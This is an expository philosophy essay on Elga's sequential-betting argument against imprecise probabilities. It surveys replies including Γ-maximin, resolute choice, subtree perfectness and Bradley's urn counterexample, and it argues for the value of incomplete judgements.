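One could also leave Sally's beliefs alone and require her, when she refuses bet 1, to plan to accept bet 2 and keep to the plan. Or one could hold that each refusal is permissible but that refusing both bets in sequence is irrational. Elga objects to both ideas by comparing two situations. In one, Sally, who cares only about money, has just refused bet 1 and is offered bet 2. In the other, she was only ever offered bet 2. Her beliefs about H are the same in both situations, and so are the consequences of accepting or refusing bet 2. Elga concludes that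 rationality cannot require her to accept bet 2 in one situation and leave it optional in the other. A rule against breaking plans is also implausible if Sally doesn't mind breaking hers.

### The bets as desirable gambles

With the payoff for H written first, the bets are (−10, 15) and (15, −10). As we saw, neither is desirable for the subject, but their sum (5, 5) is in A_des and so must be desirable. This is coherent because D3 requires the sum of desirable gambles to be desirable, but doesn't require the terms of a desirable sum to be. She cannot coherently prefer abstaining to each bet, since the reverses of the bets add up to a sure loss. So if she refuses both, she must be undecided about at least one.

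Suppose first that she has to choose a complete plan at the start.

| Plan | Payoff if H | Payoff otherwise | Has the highest expectation when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | p is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Accept bet 1 only | −10 | 15 | p is at most 0.4 |
| Accept bet 2 only | 15 | −10 | p is at least 0.6 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | never |

The difference between accepting both bets and refusing both is (5, 5), so by K4 and K2 she must reject the plan of refusing both under every coherent K. Maximality and E-admissibility both rule it out, although they gave different results in the previous section, where she could not take both bets. She cannot reject any of the other three plans, because each is best for some p in her interval.

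Now suppose she chooses one bet at a time. If she has refused bet 1, her remaining options are 0 and (15, −10). If she has accepted it, they are (−10, 15) and (5, 5). In both cases, accepting bet 2 adds (15, −10) to what she already has. Neither this gamble nor its reverse is in D, so she may accept or refuse bet 2 whatever she did before. More generally, under De Bock and de Cooman's link between desirability and choice, adding the same gamble to every option on a menu never changes which options the subject rejects. Accepting an earlier bet adds the same gamble to every later option. When we apply the theory to each choice separately, it therefore matches Elga's view that Sally's past should make no difference.

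Under E-admissibility, the two refusals rely on different distributions. Refusing bet 1 is best when p is 0.8, and refusing bet 2 is best when p is 0.2. The rule requires a single distribution within each choice but allows it to change between choices. Levi accepted this consequence. According to Elga, he thought that banning such changes would impose "an excessive rigidity" on people's probability judgements over time.

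### The assumption about sequences

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that Elga's argument cannot rest only on the principle that one should never choose an option when another on the menu is certain to be better. The principle does not apply because the subject never has a menu that contains both "accept both" and "refuse both". When she decides about bet 1, she can still accept or refuse bet 2 whichever answer she gives. Once she has refused bet 1, she can no longer get the sure gain from accepting both, and she can only choose between bet 2 and nothing.

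The argument instead depends on three claims that cannot all be true:

- Anyone who refuses both bets is irrational.
- Each bet is optional for the subject, so that she may refuse bet 1 when it is offered, and may refuse bet 2 if it is the only bet on offer.
- Rationality requires the same of her at bet 2 whether or not she has refused bet 1.

The first claim implies that she must accept bet 2 once she has refused bet 1. The third implies that she must then accept bet 2 even if it is the only bet on offer, which contradicts the second. Elga gives up the second claim, and with it imprecise probabilities. The argument depends most on the third claim, because it turns a judgement about a sequence into a requirement on a single choice.

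In *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, Huntley and Troffaes (2011) study a precise version of this assumption. A way of choosing is subtree perfect if, at any later stage that some optimal plan reaches, the same choices are permissible whether we consider that stage alone or as part of the whole problem. Our subject violates this condition. After refusing bet 1, she may accept or refuse bet 2 if we consider that stage alone. But in the whole problem, the only unrejected plan that reaches this stage has her accept bet 2.

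Huntley and Troffaes prove that subtree perfectness is possible only if the choices come from a complete ranking, in which any two options are either ordered or tied. Anyone who demands subtree perfectness has therefore already ruled out incomplete preferences. So Elga's result looks more like a consequence of how he evaluates sequences than a discovery about imprecise probabilities. The example still meets a weaker condition, that every unrejected plan consists of choices that are permissible when she comes to make them. She can therefore carry out any of the three good plans permissibly, but the rules for single choices don't ensure that she will.

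### Choosing cautiously, with foresight

Elga has conceded one counterexample. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend Γ-maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the highest lower prevision. A subject who follows this rule can predict her own choices. If she accepts bet 1, she will later accept bet 2, because having both bets guarantees a gain of 5, while bet 1 alone has a lower prevision of −5. If she refuses bet 1, she will later refuse bet 2, because its lower prevision is −5 and refusing gives 0. Her initial choice is therefore between 5 and 0, so she accepts bet 1.

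Chandler proves that this works for every interval of probabilities, provided the subject is certain that she will remain rational, remember her first choice and not change her mind about H. Even with these provisos, E-admissibility and maximality allow her to refuse both bets. (Chandler's printed calculation for E-admissibility uses the distribution under which H is certainly false, which favours accepting bet 1. The other distribution in the example, under which H is certainly true, gives the stated result.)

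As Elga mentions in the errata, the rule can lead people to pay to avoid information. The following example adapts a puzzle by Roger White, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Suppose the subject knows nothing about whether a certain statement is true. Someone who does know writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The coin is painted so that the subject cannot tell heads from tails, and then tossed. A bet that gains 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails has an expectation of 0.5, so she wants it. But if she reads the side that landed uppermost, her probability for heads becomes as imprecise as her probability for the statement, which is anywhere from 0 to 1. The bet's lower prevision is then −2, and she refuses it whichever side she sees. Foreseeing this, she would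 pay any amount below 0.5 not to look.

Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, raises a more basic objection. Γ-maximin ranks all options, but one reason for using imprecise probabilities was to let people leave some options unranked.

### Keeping a plan

Defenders of "resolute choice", such as Edward McClennen, hold that a rational person may have to follow a plan even when it doesn't particularly serve her desires at the time. On this view, a subject offered the two bets adopts one of the three unrejected plans and carries it out. If she has planned to accept only bet 2, she refuses bet 1 and then accepts bet 2, even though she would have been free to refuse it had it been offered alone.

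Resolute choice is most controversial when a plan requires someone to do what she would now prefer not to do. Sally's plan does not require this, because she has no preference between taking and refusing bet 2. The plan only settles what her preferences leave open, so Elga's comparison with breaking mirrors seems too harsh. But her lack of preference also makes it harder to defend the claim that she *must* keep the plan. If she drops it for no reason, she has not acted against any of her preferences, so calling her irrational requires a norm about plans that does not come from her beliefs and desires. If there is no such norm, planning is good advice, but refusing both bets may still be rational.

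### Letting earlier choices constrain later ones

Several philosophers have proposed rules that connect the choices directly. Bradley describes three:

- Sarah Moss suggests that a person "identifies with" one distribution in her credal set and acts on it. She may change to another, but rarely does so within a short time, so the distribution that leads her to refuse bet 1 also leads her to accept bet 2.
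- Susanna Rinard treats the distributions as different ways of making a vague state of belief precise. It is then indeterminate whether refusing bet 1 is permissible, and likewise for bet 2, but refusing both is determinately impermissible because no distribution supports it.
- Sud (2014) requires people to look ahead and avoid first steps that could be part of a bad sequence. Refusing bet 1 could be followed by refusing bet 2, so the subject has to accept bet 1.

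Sud's rule excludes too much in this example because it also prevents her from taking only bet 2, the best plan if p is above 0.6. In *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, Roberts (2013) shares Rinard's starting point and argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise belief is a case of vagueness.

Bradley's counterexample applies to all three rules. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw a marble, replace it, and draw again. Before either draw, the subject chooses between bets on red and blue for the first marble, then between bets on "not blue" and "not red" for the second. Many people prefer the bets with known probabilities, red and "not red". But preferring red to blue requires a probability for blue below 1/3, and preferring "not red" to "not blue" requires one above 1/3. No single distribution supports both preferences, so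 rules that link the two choices to one distribution exclude this pair of choices, just as they exclude refusing both of Elga's bets.

This is awkward for people who adopted imprecise probabilities to make sense of such preferences. Bradley grants that the problem may be avoidable, since the two choices in the urn example concern different draws, whereas Elga's bets both concern H. One could require the same distribution only for bets on the same event, but this restriction needs its own justification.

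### Accepting that both refusals can be rational

Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. As Bradley later summarises their view, a decision rule is defective if it *obliges* someone to end up with a sure loss, but not if it merely permits one. Maximality and E-admissibility pass this test because the subject is always free to accept a bet.

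One argument for this reply is that Elga's reasoning is not specific to probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, if it worked, it would also show that there are no incommensurable goods. Suppose a woman with an offer of a teaching job cannot decide whether she would rather be a nurse, and a slightly higher or lower salary would not settle the matter. She gives up the teaching job for a nursing job, then gives up the nursing job for the same teaching job at a lower salary. She could not compare the two jobs in either exchange, yet she ends up with less than she had. She has made a mistake, or at least been careless, but it would be strange to conclude that she must have had an exact exchange rate between teaching and nursing.

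The reply denies Elga's main premise, which many people find compelling. The subject knew about both bets, wanted only money, and turned down a sure gain of 5. Elga admits to having no further argument for the premise and instead invites readers to imagine the case vividly. Perhaps the best response is to agree that something went wrong in her sequence of choices, but deny that this shows a defect in her beliefs about H.

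### Why leave a judgement incomplete?

Exact probabilities would prevent the problem, but they commit people to opinions for which they may have no grounds. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The evidence does not determine how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste, so more thought or a better memory would not produce a number.

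Spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, as is commonly suggested, gives results that depend on how one describes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions two inversely related quantities from climate science, the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. Suppose a scientist knows only that the time is between 1 and 2 hours. If she spreads her probability evenly over the time, it has probability 1/2 of being below 1.5 hours. If she spreads it evenly over the rate, the probability is 2/3. Her ignorance is the same under both descriptions, so neither number represents it. The set of all distributions represents it because that set does not depend on the description.

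Exact probabilities also make it harder to record how much evidence supports an opinion. Someone who has seen a hundred tosses of a coin, about half of them heads, and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both give heads a probability of 1/2. Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the two people will respond differently to another toss, since only the second will change her mind much. This is true, but it does not explain why either of them might prefer to bet on the familiar coin now.

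However, judgements can be so imprecise that evidence does not change them. If a subject's probability for a hypothesis could be anything from 0 to 1, then evidence that is nine times as likely under the hypothesis as under its negation leaves the interval unchanged. If the interval is instead 0.1 to 0.9, the same evidence moves it to 0.5 to about 0.99. The case for incompleteness therefore supports including the opinions a subject has rather than starting with none.

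Elga's argument also does not help anyone decide which exact probabilities to adopt. A 2026 forum post that shares his paper's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, endorsed his conclusion and used it to dismiss an argument, which relies on imprecise probabilities, that people have no impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to another. But if two people may reasonably adopt different exact probabilities, they may also reach opposite conclusions about what to do, and each conclusion depends on a number that the evidence did not supply.

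Benavoli and colleagues describe what can go wrong when a model does not allow for indecision. To train language models, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, without letting them say that they cannot compare the two. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The developers then record two contradictory preferences for a person who had no preference between the answers.

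### A norm for the remaining options

The axioms for K imply that the subject should reject the plan of refusing both bets, but they do not determine which of the other three plans she should adopt, so she needs a further norm. She could pick one distribution from her credal set and use it for every undecided bet on H. She could adopt an unrejected plan and keep to it, or choose the plan with the highest lower prevision, which is to accept both bets. Any of these policies keeps her from refusing both bets. None requires her to believe that p has an exact value, and she may pick a different distribution or plan on another occasion.

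None of these norms follows from coherence either. The axioms concern her beliefs about desirability, and the link to choice determines which options she should reject from one menu at a time. Neither settles whether her choices must also be consistent with her earlier ones, so Elga and Levi can disagree about that while accepting the same mathematics. If she tosses a fair coin for each bet to decide whether to take it, she breaks none of the axioms, but she has a one in four chance of refusing both.
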